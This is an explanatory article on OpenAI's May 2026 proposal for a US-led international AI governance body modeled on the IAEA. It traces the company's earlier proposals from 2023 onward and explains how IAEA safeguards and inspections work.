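# OpenAI's call for a US-led global AI body that includes China

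## What OpenAI said on 13 May 2026, and the background

On 13 May 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, called for a global body to govern artificial intelligence, led by the United States and including China. Chris Lehane, who runs the company's policy work, told reporters about the proposal at its Washington offices, hours before President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing. He said the body could be modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that since 1957 has promoted civilian nuclear energy and checked that countries do not divert it to weapons. He said one way to create it would be to connect the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that tests the most capable AI models, with the AI safety institutes that other governments are setting up.

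Lehane said all of this in answer to a question about the summit. Nothing in the press accounts suggests that he offered a draft charter, a list of members or a budget. Some later retellings added details he had not supplied, so his exact words matter.

### The briefing

The fullest account, Maggie Eastland's Bloomberg article *OpenAI floats idea of global AI governance body with US, China*, quotes two sentences from Lehane. He said that AI, at least on some level, "transcends a lot of the prevailing or traditional trade type of issues", and he saw "an opportunity to really start to build something up globally", in which countries around the world, including China, would "potentially participate".

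Everything else is Eastland's paraphrase, including the part that made the headlines, about a body "led by the US and including China as a member". In the sentences she quoted, Lehane mentioned neither a leader nor members, and spoke only of building "something". She also reported his view that the US could use its lead in the technology to create a global governance mechanism, and that this would result in safer, more resilient systems. There is no particular reason to doubt the paraphrase. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), a newsletter, carried the same two quotations on 15 May and likewise described a global system that "could include China". But a paraphrase isn't enough to establish details such as whether Lehane thought the US should run the body permanently or just get it started.

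The wording remained tentative. The body "could resemble" the IAEA, linking institutes was "one way" to establish it, and OpenAI "would support" it, which is a weaker commitment than trying to create it.

The nuclear comparison also leaves unclear which of the IAEA's jobs the AI body would copy. As Eastland reported it, the IAEA sets global safety standards for nuclear energy in order to prevent the spread of weapons. But safety standards address accidents and radiation, while the agency's work against weapons relies on safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which it checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. An AI body modeled on the safety work would mostly write guidance, while one modeled on safeguards would need inspectors and a right of entry. It's impossible to tell whether Lehane ran the two together or the paraphrase did, so the comparison is weak evidence of how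 much power he had in mind.

He also said OpenAI had already raised in Washington the idea of linking AI safety institutes, though Eastland did not report who heard it or how they responded. She noted that White House officials had earlier indicated they would reject global governance of AI, and that it was unclear whether the administration would welcome global guidelines that include China.

Lehane also said that OpenAI had called on the US to require government researchers to evaluate cutting-edge models, so that the tests could take place in a classified setting. There, testers with security clearances can compare a model's answers with secret information, about weapons for instance, that the company's own staff may not see. This went further than the administration wanted. The White House was then preparing an executive order that emphasized voluntary review, and the order Trump signed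 on 2 June kept review voluntary. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI CEO to Share Oversight Ideas in Wake of Trump AI Order* (2026), companies may choose to submit a model, and the government then has at most 30 days with it before release.

Classified testing is hard to reconcile with Chinese membership. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank that favors US–China talks on how to test models, wants clear limits on what the two sides tell each other. It says neither should explain how it tries to make models disclose sensitive data, or share specialized knowledge in fields like biology that could raise the risks. Under those limits, a joint body could compare general methods, but each country would keep its most alarming results to itself. Neither Bloomberg nor Axios reported Lehane saying what limits he would set.

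### What the retellings added

Fox Business, in *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S.*, stayed close to Bloomberg's report, although its headline said the body "would" include China and its photo caption said it "could". Other outlets departed further from Bloomberg. On 14 May the Pakistani daily The Express Tribune, in *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), cited Bloomberg for a "formal multilateral framework" and listed the body's reported tasks: setting safety benchmarks, sharing information about risks, and coordinating policy on high-risk uses. Eastland's Bloomberg report contains neither the framework nor the list.

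The same newspaper published another article on 31 May. The Express Tribune's *AI meets geopolitics* (2026) called China a "co-equal stakeholder", again citing Bloomberg as its source. This is a serious error, because equal standing for China is close to the opposite of a body under American leadership. An official in Beijing who read only this version would think OpenAI had floated a much better offer than it had. MEXC's *OpenAI advocates for AI governance body globally* (2026), an article on the cryptocurrency site, said OpenAI had called for a "global regulator" and for the same regulation as nuclear energy. Lehane named the IAEA as something the new body might resemble, but Eastland did not report him asking for nuclear-style regulation.

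OpenAI does not seem to have published a document with the remarks, so the evidence for what it proposed on 13 May comes from news reports, and such errors are harder to catch. OpenAI's policy newsletter that day, *Intelligence as a Utility*, announced the opening of the Washington office, backed a federal bill on children's online safety and an Illinois bill on AI safety, and described AI as a future "global utility", like electricity. It did not mention an international body. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published three weeks later, set out a three-part strategy for American institutions: a national framework, a stronger CAISI, and a plan to make the country more resilient to AI's dangers.

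Sources differ even on Lehane's title. Bloomberg and the Axios newsletter called him vice president of global affairs. OpenAI's own newsletter of 13 May gives Chief Global Affairs Officer, the title Lehane (2026) used in a letter to the leaders of Congress on 26 May. Albergotti (2025), in *OpenAI to open first DC office to push policy goals*, had already used it in July 2025, so a recent promotion doesn't explain the difference. Chief Global Affairs Officer is almost certainly right, and Bloomberg had switched to it by June.

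### Frontier AI and the case for common rules

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Few companies can build them, because training one takes enormous amounts of computing power. In April, Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) described OpenAI and its rival Anthropic as the two biggest frontier model companies. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI also build advanced models in the US, and DeepSeek is among the leading developers in China. By early June, Anthropic's investors valued it at $965 billion, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $1 trillion.

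Competition is the usual explanation for why a company in that position would ask governments to set rules for it. Suppose two labs each have a model nearly ready for release, and another month of testing might reveal a dangerous flaw. If both wait, neither falls behind, but if only one waits, it loses customers to the other, and perhaps investors and staff. Whatever its rival does, each lab is commercially better off releasing now, so both release, even if both would have preferred that everyone wait. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. A rule that makes both labs wait gets them out of it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made this case in a July op-ed that SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, arguing that an international forum could "guard against the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing".

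The argument works only if the rule covers every competitor who could overtake the labs that obey it, and if each party can verify that the others are keeping the agreement. A lab that suspects its rivals of cheating is in the same position as it was before the agreement.

According to a US Commerce Department analysis that Axios cited that week, the leading Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the American frontier. If that is roughly right, a testing rule that delayed American releases by a few weeks would reduce the US lead very little, and Washington could adopt one without asking Beijing. A rule that held models back for a year could erase the lead, so the case for including China in the system grows stronger as the limits get stricter.

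Anthropic drew a different conclusion. The day after Lehane's briefing, it published a blog post calling for stricter export controls (the US rules that limit which countries and companies may obtain advanced chips or models) and firmer defenses against Chinese theft of intellectual property. Under this approach, the US deals with the race by lengthening its lead. The US could in principle pursue both policies, but tightening the supply of chips to China would make it harder to persuade China to join a US-led body.

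OpenAI may also favor rules out of self-interest, since large companies can afford compliance departments and one rulebook is cheaper to follow than many. Lehane's July essay, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), warned against a "patchwork" of state laws that would slow American companies down, and presented a national standard as the foundation for a global one. In an interview the day before the briefing, published as Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026), Lehane had argued that AI companies could get crushed by bad politics unless they found ways to share the wealth they create.

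OpenAI probably has both motives. Its call for compulsory testing is some evidence of sincerity, because the White House was offering a gentler, voluntary version that the company could simply have welcomed. The Illinois bill it endorsed on 13 May would also require independent audits of large developers. But a test that every frontier lab must pass would not put OpenAI behind its American rivals, so the company was giving up less than it seems. The prisoner's dilemma is still real even though the person describing it has a financial stake in one of the parties.

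### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute, whatever its official name, is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Much of its work is pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing a model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it. One common technique is to use a red team, a group of testers who try to make the model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weaknesses before release.

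CAISI, called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, does this in the United States by agreement with the companies. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, reported in its newsletter *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed voluntary testing agreements with CAISI in the run-up to the Beijing summit. OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with it.

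Lehane's suggested starting point also existed in part. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) lists the first members of a network of these institutes: the US, the UK, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. China is not among them, but it has a candidate, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as the country's self-declared counterpart to the institutes. The association dates from February 2025.

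Both sides therefore had something to connect, but it is less clear what connecting them would produce. Scientists who compare test methods do different work from inspectors who check whether a country is keeping its commitments, and CAISI sees models because companies agree to show them. Lehane named the IAEA as a model and the institutes as a route to it, but neither Bloomberg nor Axios reported how he would get from the institutes to such a body.

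### Mythos and the spring of 2026

Lehane's remarks might have attracted less attention a year earlier, before Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April Anthropic (2026) announced that the model's abilities could reshape cybersecurity. The company withheld it from the public and gave access to a restricted group, under the name Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software first. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

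The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, described Mythos as a general-purpose model, similar to Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, rather than a specialized hacking tool. He wrote that it had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. He thought the restriction was justified and expected that such abilities would not stay rare for long. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 2 June. About 50 organizations had had access from the start, and the company was adding roughly 150 more.

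Attackers and defenders can find the same flaws, but defenders have the slower job because somebody must confirm each flaw, write a fix and get it installed on every affected machine. In mid-May, 32 members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, wrote to the White House's cyber director that this work might not keep pace with the discovery of flaws. They added that the lesson of Mythos was "not limited to cybersecurity or to just one company".

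Mythos also made the subject easier to raise with Beijing, since banks and hospitals in both countries run on vulnerable software. On 8 May MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, cited the model as the reason to open a government-to-government dialogue on AI risk. They said the talks should lay the groundwork for a common understanding and leave specific outcomes for later. Before the American delegation left for China, officials said they would explore a regular channel for discussing AI. The two governments had not yet agreed to hold regular talks when Lehane suggested a permanent institution.

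### Who leads, who belongs, and what the body does

His remarks left open three questions, on which the rest of the subject turns.

The first is who would lead. Lehane argued that the US can shape the rules because it is ahead in the technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument on 14 May, telling CNBC that the US and China would establish some sort of protocol on AI safety and that this was possible only because the US was in the lead. This argument gets weaker as the gap narrows, and eight months is a small lead on which to base a permanent institution. China has also had its own plan since July 2025, for a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai.

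Membership is just as unsettled. "Potentially participate" could mean a vote, an observer seat or a later invitation. It is also unclear what China would gain by accepting, particularly if export controls stayed in place, or what role countries without frontier companies would have, though the results will affect them too. The companies' own position is awkward because a handful of private firms hold the most capable AI models, whereas governments own or license dangerous nuclear material.

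The body could help institutes share test methods, set common standards or, most ambitiously, check that countries and companies obey those standards, perhaps by monitoring the large concentrations of compute that frontier training requires. Testing finished models may not be enough even for setting common standards. In June OpenAI asked for more oversight of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of building their more capable successors. As Claims Journal noted, this happens while a model is still being built. An institute that first sees the model shortly before release would be too late to observe it.

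## OpenAI's proposals for international control, 2023 to early 2026

OpenAI had been making similar suggestions for three years before Lehane's briefing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, cited the IAEA as a precedent in the US Senate in May 2023, and later in Abu Dhabi, Dubai, New Delhi and *The Washington Post*. OpenAI's proposals changed considerably over this period. In 2023 it described an international authority that could inspect AI systems and restrict their release. It later asked the White House to prevent China from obtaining American AI, and by April 2026 it was suggesting a network of institutes that would share information and coordinate tests.

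### Licenses and inspections, 2023

Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out. He asked the government to consider licensing or registration for anyone developing or releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities" (Altman, 2023, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*). He also said policymakers should consider how to apply licensing worldwide and examine "potential intergovernmental oversight mechanisms".

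During questioning, Senator Dick Durbin asked how an international authority could get the power to regulate everyone fairly. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher testifying beside Altman, said he would like the US to lead such an organization, and that it would have to involve the whole world. Altman agreed that the US should "lead here and do things first", but said that "to be effective, we do need something global", according to the U.S. Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*. He admitted that this sounded naive, but said countries had done it before with the IAEA.

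He also explained why other countries might go along. Building these models takes specialized chips, few chips are good enough, and the US has power over the companies involved. Washington could therefore set standards that other countries "would need to collaborate with". They would join because they needed the chips. None of OpenAI's later proposals in this period gave as clear a reason to accept American leadership. The reasoning is weakest for China, though, because Washington had started cutting it off from the best chips in October 2022, and a threat to withhold chips has less force against a country that already can't buy them.

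In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Altman agrees with Senator Lindsey Graham that a licensing agency should be able to take a license away. Graham then says the US will never quite get this right unless it does something about "the China part of it". Altman replies that this is why "it doesn't necessarily have to be a world organization", provided that some standard or set of controls has global effect. His answer leaves open whether China would be a member, since controls on chips can affect China without its consent.

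Six days after the hearing, OpenAI published a much fuller proposal, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short essay signed by Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The essay was about future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI" (artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people at most tasks). The three thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

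The essay's central idea was "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". Any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, would come under an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely systems were deployed, and set security requirements. The choice of threshold matters because an authority can measure chips and electricity use before training starts, but can measure capability only by testing an existing model. The three founders thought that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way" toward making the scheme workable.

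The essay treated the pace of progress separately and suggested two ways to control it. Major governments could set up a joint project that absorbed many existing efforts, or the leading developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grew each year, backed by the new organization's power. The essay gave no figure for the limit or way to measure it. A lab that reached the limit midyear would presumably have to hold its next model back until the new year, even if it had already paid for the training. The cap addressed the race between labs more directly than OpenAI's other suggestions from these years, because it would have restricted how fast every lab could advance.

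Under the proposal, companies and open-source projects could build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licenses or audits. The founders put the systems of 2023 below that threshold because their risks seemed comparable to those of other internet technologies, so OpenAI's own products at the time would have been exempt. The authority would deal only with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Individual countries would decide questions such as what an AI may say.

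OpenAI expected companies to begin by voluntarily adopting some of the rules that such an agency might one day impose. Individual countries would then put the rules into effect, and the agency itself would come "eventually". The founders did not explain what would move the process from one step to the next. They also did not mention the US or China, although an authority over "any effort" above the threshold could hardly work without covering Chinese labs. They rejected a halt to superintelligence partly because it would require "something like a global surveillance regime". Tracking compute worldwide would need some of the same monitoring, on a smaller scale.

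On 6 June, Altman told an audience in the United Arab Emirates that AI posed an "existential risk" and suggested an agency like the IAEA to oversee it (Euronews, *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for an international agency*, 2023). Four days later, he told a conference in Beijing by video that China should play a key role in shaping the guardrails for AI, and that "the stakes for global cooperation have never been higher" (The Japan Times, 2023). This statement to a Chinese audience was the warmest about Chinese participation that anyone at OpenAI made before 2026.

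On 22 June, Altman answered the senators' follow-up questions in writing. In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) supported registration, disclosure and licensing for "future generations of the most highly capable foundation models". He compared this with the licenses governments require in air travel, drug manufacturing and banking. Licensees might have to assess a model's risks before releasing it.

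### A coalition against authoritarian AI, 2024

In February 2024 Altman repeated the call for an IAEA-like body at a government summit in Dubai (AP News, *OpenAI CEO warns that 'societal misalignments' could make artificial intelligence dangerous*, 2024). He presented the problem differently in "Who will control the future of AI?", an op-ed published in *The Washington Post* on 25 July. There he asked the US to lead a "global coalition of like-minded countries" (quoted in Business Insider, *Sam Altman says the US has to do 4 things*, 2024).

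Altman argued that either the US and its allies would spread AI's benefits and open up access to it, or governments that do not share their values would use it to entrench their power. "There is no third option," he wrote, as quoted in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024). He mentioned China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, alongside Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner would rule the world. He warned that authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to overtake the US, and that if they took the lead, they would force companies to hand over user data and would build new cyberweapons.

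Altman set out four tasks: protect AI companies' secrets from theft, build data centers and power plants, settle the rules on exports and foreign investment, and create institutions to set norms for AI around the world. He offered several models for these institutions. Axios (2024) quoted him recalling his earlier idea of "something akin to" the IAEA and suggesting another model, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's system of addresses. Business Insider reported that he also suggested an investment fund that countries committed to safe AI would pay into.

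These would be very different institutions. The IAEA sends inspectors into member countries, ICANN keeps a shared technical system running, and a fund hands out money. Altman did not choose between them, and wrote that finding the right decision-making body was important, but that "the bottom line" was that democratic countries had built a lead because their political system had empowered companies and researchers.

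The op-ed, often read as the moment OpenAI turned against China, cast the country as a rival. A coalition of like-minded countries would presumably not have had China as a founding member, but coalitions often negotiate with outsiders. The reports in Axios, Business Insider and Fortune mention no plan for dealing with Beijing, but that is only weak evidence that Altman ruled one out.

### Two submissions to the Trump White House, 2025

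Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and his administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI sent its response on 13 March (Lehane, 2025).

Lehane presented AI as a contest with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which he said was determined to overtake the US by 2030. He argued that American-led AI had to prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". His immediate concern was R1, a model DeepSeek had recently released. He considered it at best equal to several American models, but took it as a sign that the US lead was "not wide and is narrowing". He also warned against building on DeepSeek's models in critical infrastructure, because the CCP could force the company to alter them to cause harm, and Chinese law could compel it to hand over users' data.

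Lehane built his international proposals on a Biden-era export rule that sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier would be open to countries that committed to democratic principles for AI. The middle tier would hold countries with a record of letting restricted chips leak to America's adversaries, and they could earn a place in the top tier. China and a small group of states aligned with it would make up the bottom tier and be "prohibited from accessing democratic AI systems". He also wanted the US to coordinate global bans on Chinese AI infrastructure, including Huawei's chips.

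The closest proposal to an international body was a "Compact for AI" among US allies and partners. Members would get easier access to capital and supply chains for data centers, and would agree on common standards for protecting them. The compact could eventually grow into a global network to compete with China's infrastructure alliances. It would have no inspectors and no power over model releases, and membership would depend on a country's politics rather than on how capable its models were.

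Within the United States, Lehane asked for a "purely voluntary and optional" arrangement in which companies would share information with the government and let it test their models. Participants would get protection from state laws on the security of frontier models. He gave the example of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Less than two years earlier, Altman had told senators that he supported licenses.

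Lehane (2025) wrote to the White House again on 27 October, mostly about electricity. China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the US had added 51. He called this difference the "electron gap" and proposed a national target of 100 gigawatts a year. He again proposed that testing with CAISI be voluntary, with protection from state laws as the incentive. He did not propose an international body. CAISI's international work would include coordinating American representation in standards organizations to "guard against burdensome international regulations".

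### Safety institutes and a return to the IAEA

Ten days later, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) took quite a different tone. It distinguished two ways AI might develop. If AI turned out to be a "normal technology", like printing or the internet, ordinary policy would be enough, and systems at around the level of 2025 should face minimal extra regulation. If superintelligence arrived at a speed humanity had never experienced, ordinary regulation probably wouldn't be enough. OpenAI thought it would then probably have to coordinate with the governments of several countries, including their safety institutes, particularly on bioterrorism and on AI that improves itself.

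OpenAI also wrote that safety research could help the world decide whether "the whole field should slow development" as it approached recursive self-improvement. This was much looser than the yearly cap of 2023, since it included no limit and no enforcer. The essay did not mention China, but it brought the safety institutes into OpenAI's thinking about international coordination six months before Lehane suggested linking them.

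Altman returned to the nuclear comparison at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. He said the world "may need something like an IAEA" and stressed that such a body should be able to respond quickly as circumstances changed. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) also reported his prediction that early versions of superintelligence could be only a couple of years away, and his warning that concentrating the technology "in one company or country could lead to ruin". The warning is hard to reconcile with a strategy meant to make American AI prevail, though the two don't flatly contradict each other, because a country can lead without a monopoly. Still, Lehane had not dwelt on the danger of American dominance in his submissions to the White House.

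OpenAI made its last and shortest proposal before the briefing on 6 April, in a policy paper concerned mainly with the American economy. Nusca (2026), in *OpenAI imagines a society with, you guessed it, super AI*, listed ideas from the paper such as a public wealth fund, higher taxes on capital gains and workplace benefits that people keep when they change jobs. The paper's international proposal was an "International AI coordination network". OpenAI's summary, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, describes this as a global system of AI institutes that would share information about risks, coordinate evaluations and respond to crises. OpenAI's announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), called the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

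The idea of connecting CAISI with foreign institutes was therefore about five weeks old when Lehane suggested it in May. He combined it with the IAEA comparison and, if Bloomberg paraphrased him correctly, added American leadership and Chinese membership.

### One view or several?

These statements may express a single position, with OpenAI emphasizing a different part each time, or they may show that OpenAI told each audience and administration what they wanted to hear. The table lists what the proposals contained.

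| Proposal | Who would lead | China | Powers | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate testimony, May 2023 | The US, at first | Left open | Licenses at home; standards with global effect | A threshold of capability |
| *Governance of superintelligence*, May 2023 | Not stated | Not mentioned | Inspect, audit, test, restrict deployment; possibly cap yearly growth | A threshold of capability or compute |
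| *Washington Post* op-ed, July 2024 | The US | A rival; any role unclear | Would depend on the model chosen | Not reported |
| Submission of March 2025 | The US | Excluded | Common security standards for data centers | None; open to allies and partners |
| Submission of October 2025 | No body proposed | A rival | None | None |
| *AI progress and recommendations*, November 2025 | Not stated | Not mentioned | Coordination between government agencies | Superintelligence too fast for ordinary policy |
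| New Delhi speech, February 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Coordination and rapid response | Not reported |
| Industrial policy paper, April 2026 | Not stated in the summary | Not stated in the summary | Share information, coordinate evaluations, respond to crises | Not stated in the summary |

The case that OpenAI has held a single view throughout is stronger than its critics tend to allow. Altman used the IAEA comparison under both Biden and Trump, and with American senators as well as foreign audiences. American leadership was part of the idea from the start, so Lehane did not invent it to please Trump. OpenAI also consistently reserved the heaviest controls for future systems. The founders exempted weaker models in 2023, Altman's written answers that June concerned "future generations", and the essay of November 2025 asked for minimal new burdens on AI at around its current level.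 On this reading, the submissions of 2025 were about present-day competition, and the international authority was still meant for later technology that would justify it. Rivalry does not rule out negotiation either, since the United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to the IAEA from its start, during the Cold War.

But a single view doesn't explain what happened to licensing. In the 2023 sequence, companies would take voluntary steps first and national rules would follow. Two years later, Lehane was asking the federal government to keep the voluntary steps and override states that tried to go further, but he did not ask for binding federal rules to replace the states' rules. OpenAI could argue that it never had fifty separate state laws in mind, but it was still opposing the closest thing to national rules that the US had produced.

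OpenAI's positions on China are also difficult to reconcile. In June 2023 Altman wanted China to play a key role, and in March 2025 Lehane wanted coordinated bans on Chinese hardware. A company could believe in both, as governments often do with rivals, but it would then probably mention safety talks with Beijing in its submission. Lehane's submission does not, although it covers copyright, power lines and a scheme for classifying every country in the world.

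The change of administration explains only part of this. Altman was already writing about democratic and authoritarian AI in July 2024, six months before Trump took office. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* connected the op-ed's timing with an election that had just become a toss-up, and suggested that Altman wanted to be heard whoever won. Altman told Axios that OpenAI would "proudly work with whoever is the next president". DeepSeek may also explain the harsher tone of 2025, because a company that sees its lead shrinking has reasons to change its mind under any president. In May 2026 OpenAI called for compulsory testing when the White House preferred voluntary review, which suggests that the company does not simply follow the administration.

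Differences in audience explain more of the variation in OpenAI's statements than changes in the presidency or the competition do. The clearest evidence comes from ten days in autumn 2025, when neither of those had changed. On 27 October, OpenAI wrote to the White House about burdensome international regulations. On 6 November, it told the public that governments might have to coordinate closely over self-improving AI. The two statements are compatible, but the officials best placed to begin international coordination on safety would not have learned from the October submission alone that OpenAI saw any need for it.

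OpenAI's belief in some eventual international body looks genuine, or at least durable, but it required little of the company while the body remained years away. The powers OpenAI proposed for such a body also shrank. The authority it proposed in 2023 could have restricted a model's deployment, whereas the network it proposed in April 2026 would have coordinated model evaluations. By then OpenAI was predicting superintelligence within a few years, so one might have expected its proposals to become more demanding.

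Outside critics attributed much of this to lobbying. Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that Altman wanted to "position the AI sector as a national champion" that deserved subsidies, as other emerging industries had. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial*, an essay published two days after the April paper, compared the company's proposals with its conduct. OpenAI had promised 20% of its compute to a team working on controlling superintelligence, but according to the essay, the team got 1 to 2%, on aging hardware, before Altman oversaw its dissolution. If those figures are right, they are evidence against a plan whose first step relied on companies acting voluntarily.

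OpenAI stated in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it had given nothing to candidates or to super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections. Brockman and his wife Anna have supported one super PAC, Leading the Future, but OpenAI said that employees who take part in politics speak for themselves. OpenAI's requests to override state laws are separate from election spending, and the company made them in its own name, in documents it approved for publication.

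## How the International Atomic Energy Agency works and what of it could apply to AI

The IAEA, which Altman and Lehane repeatedly cited, is a more limited body than their comparison suggests. It checks civilian nuclear material, mostly in countries that have promised never to build a bomb, and does not inspect the arsenals of nuclear-armed countries, including the United States and China. An AI agency built the same way would be weakest in those two countries, which matter most for AI.

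### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The first US proposal for controlling nuclear energy was far more ambitious than the IAEA. In June 1946, the American envoy Bernard Baruch asked the United Nations to create an authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining. Under the plan, no country could veto the punishment for a violation, and the US would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted nuclear weapons banned first. The talks stalled, and the Soviets tested their own weapon in 1949.

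*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which examine this failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues, at the think tank RAND, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They warn that rivals can't be expected to find a scheme fair if it locks in one country's lead. Lehane's argument that the US should use its lead to set up the body is uncomfortably close to such a scheme. But China is in a stronger position than the Soviet Union was in 1946, because it already builds advanced models.

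President Dwight Eisenhower proposed something smaller in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. The nuclear powers would give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would make it available for electricity, medicine and farming. The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, followed in October 1956 and took effect in July 1957. It needed ratification by 18 countries, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the UK and the US. The Soviet Union joined, although the agency could legally have opened without it.

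The US led the creation of the IAEA by proposing it and pushing the negotiations along, and it keeps the official copy of the Statute. But the Statute is based on "the sovereign equality of all its members", and the US has one vote, like every other member. If Lehane meant this kind of leadership, China could accept his proposal much more easily than one for a body that Washington runs.

Under the Statute, a country that took material or equipment from the agency had to promise not to use it for any military purpose and had to let inspectors in. A country that didn't ask for help had no such obligations. The fuel bank was little used because countries mostly bought reactors and uranium directly from the US and other suppliers, so the Statute alone would have left inspectors with limited work.

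The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Article III, reproduced in Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*, obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. In exchange, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on access to AI models, those countries got a share in peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. By May 2023, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*, 182 states had concluded comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all the nuclear material in a country.

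Governments first set up the agency with light duties, and most of its inspection duties came from a separate treaty more than a decade later. Lehane's idea of starting with existing institutes resembles the first step, but he offered no equivalent of the later treaty.

### From declaration to referral

The agency has three main parts. All members meet once a year in the General Conference, where each has one vote and budgets need a two-thirds majority. The 35-member Board of Governors makes most decisions about inspections. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a comparison of security agreements, 13 of its seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference fills the other 22 by election. The Board decides most questions by simple majority, and no member has a veto. The third part is the secretariat, which consists of the permanent staff,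 including the inspectors. The Board appoints a Director General to run it for four years, with the conference's approval. The agency's Statute forbids the staff to take instructions from any government.

A country with a comprehensive agreement starts by declaring its nuclear material and describing the plants that hold it. It must send the agency the design of a new plant before any nuclear material goes in, so inspectors can decide where to measure and where to put cameras and seals. The plant's operators then keep accounts of everything that enters and leaves, and the government reports the totals.

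If a plant begins the year with 500 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 100 and ships out 90, it should have 510 left. Inspectors count items, take samples for laboratory analysis, check the seals and review the camera footage. If they find 508, the missing two kilograms may be a measurement error, or somebody may be stealing amounts small enough to look like one. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists other tricks, such as borrowing material from a second plant for the day of the inspection or replacing fuel rods with dummies.

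The agency can't track every gram of nuclear material, so it plans inspections around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount that could be enough to make a bomb. It also estimates how long it would take to convert the material into bomb components, which determines how quickly inspectors need to notice a theft.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|---|
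| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as a pure compound; 1–3 months in used fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | The same as for plutonium |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Money and politics, as well as physics, affect the IAEA's thresholds for nuclear material. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, while the IAEA uses 8. Adopting the lower number would require the IAEA to inspect about twice as often, and Moore considers it chronically underfunded already. The governments that pay for inspections therefore have a reason to leave the threshold where it is. An AI agency with a compute threshold would face the same pressure, probably from companies as well.

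When inspectors find a violation, they report it to the Director General, who informs the Board. The Board tells the country to correct the problem and reports it to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can also cut off the agency's assistance, ask for materials back and recommend that the General Conference suspend the country's membership privileges. It cannot impose sanctions or close a plant. Only the Security Council or individual governments can apply that sort of pressure.

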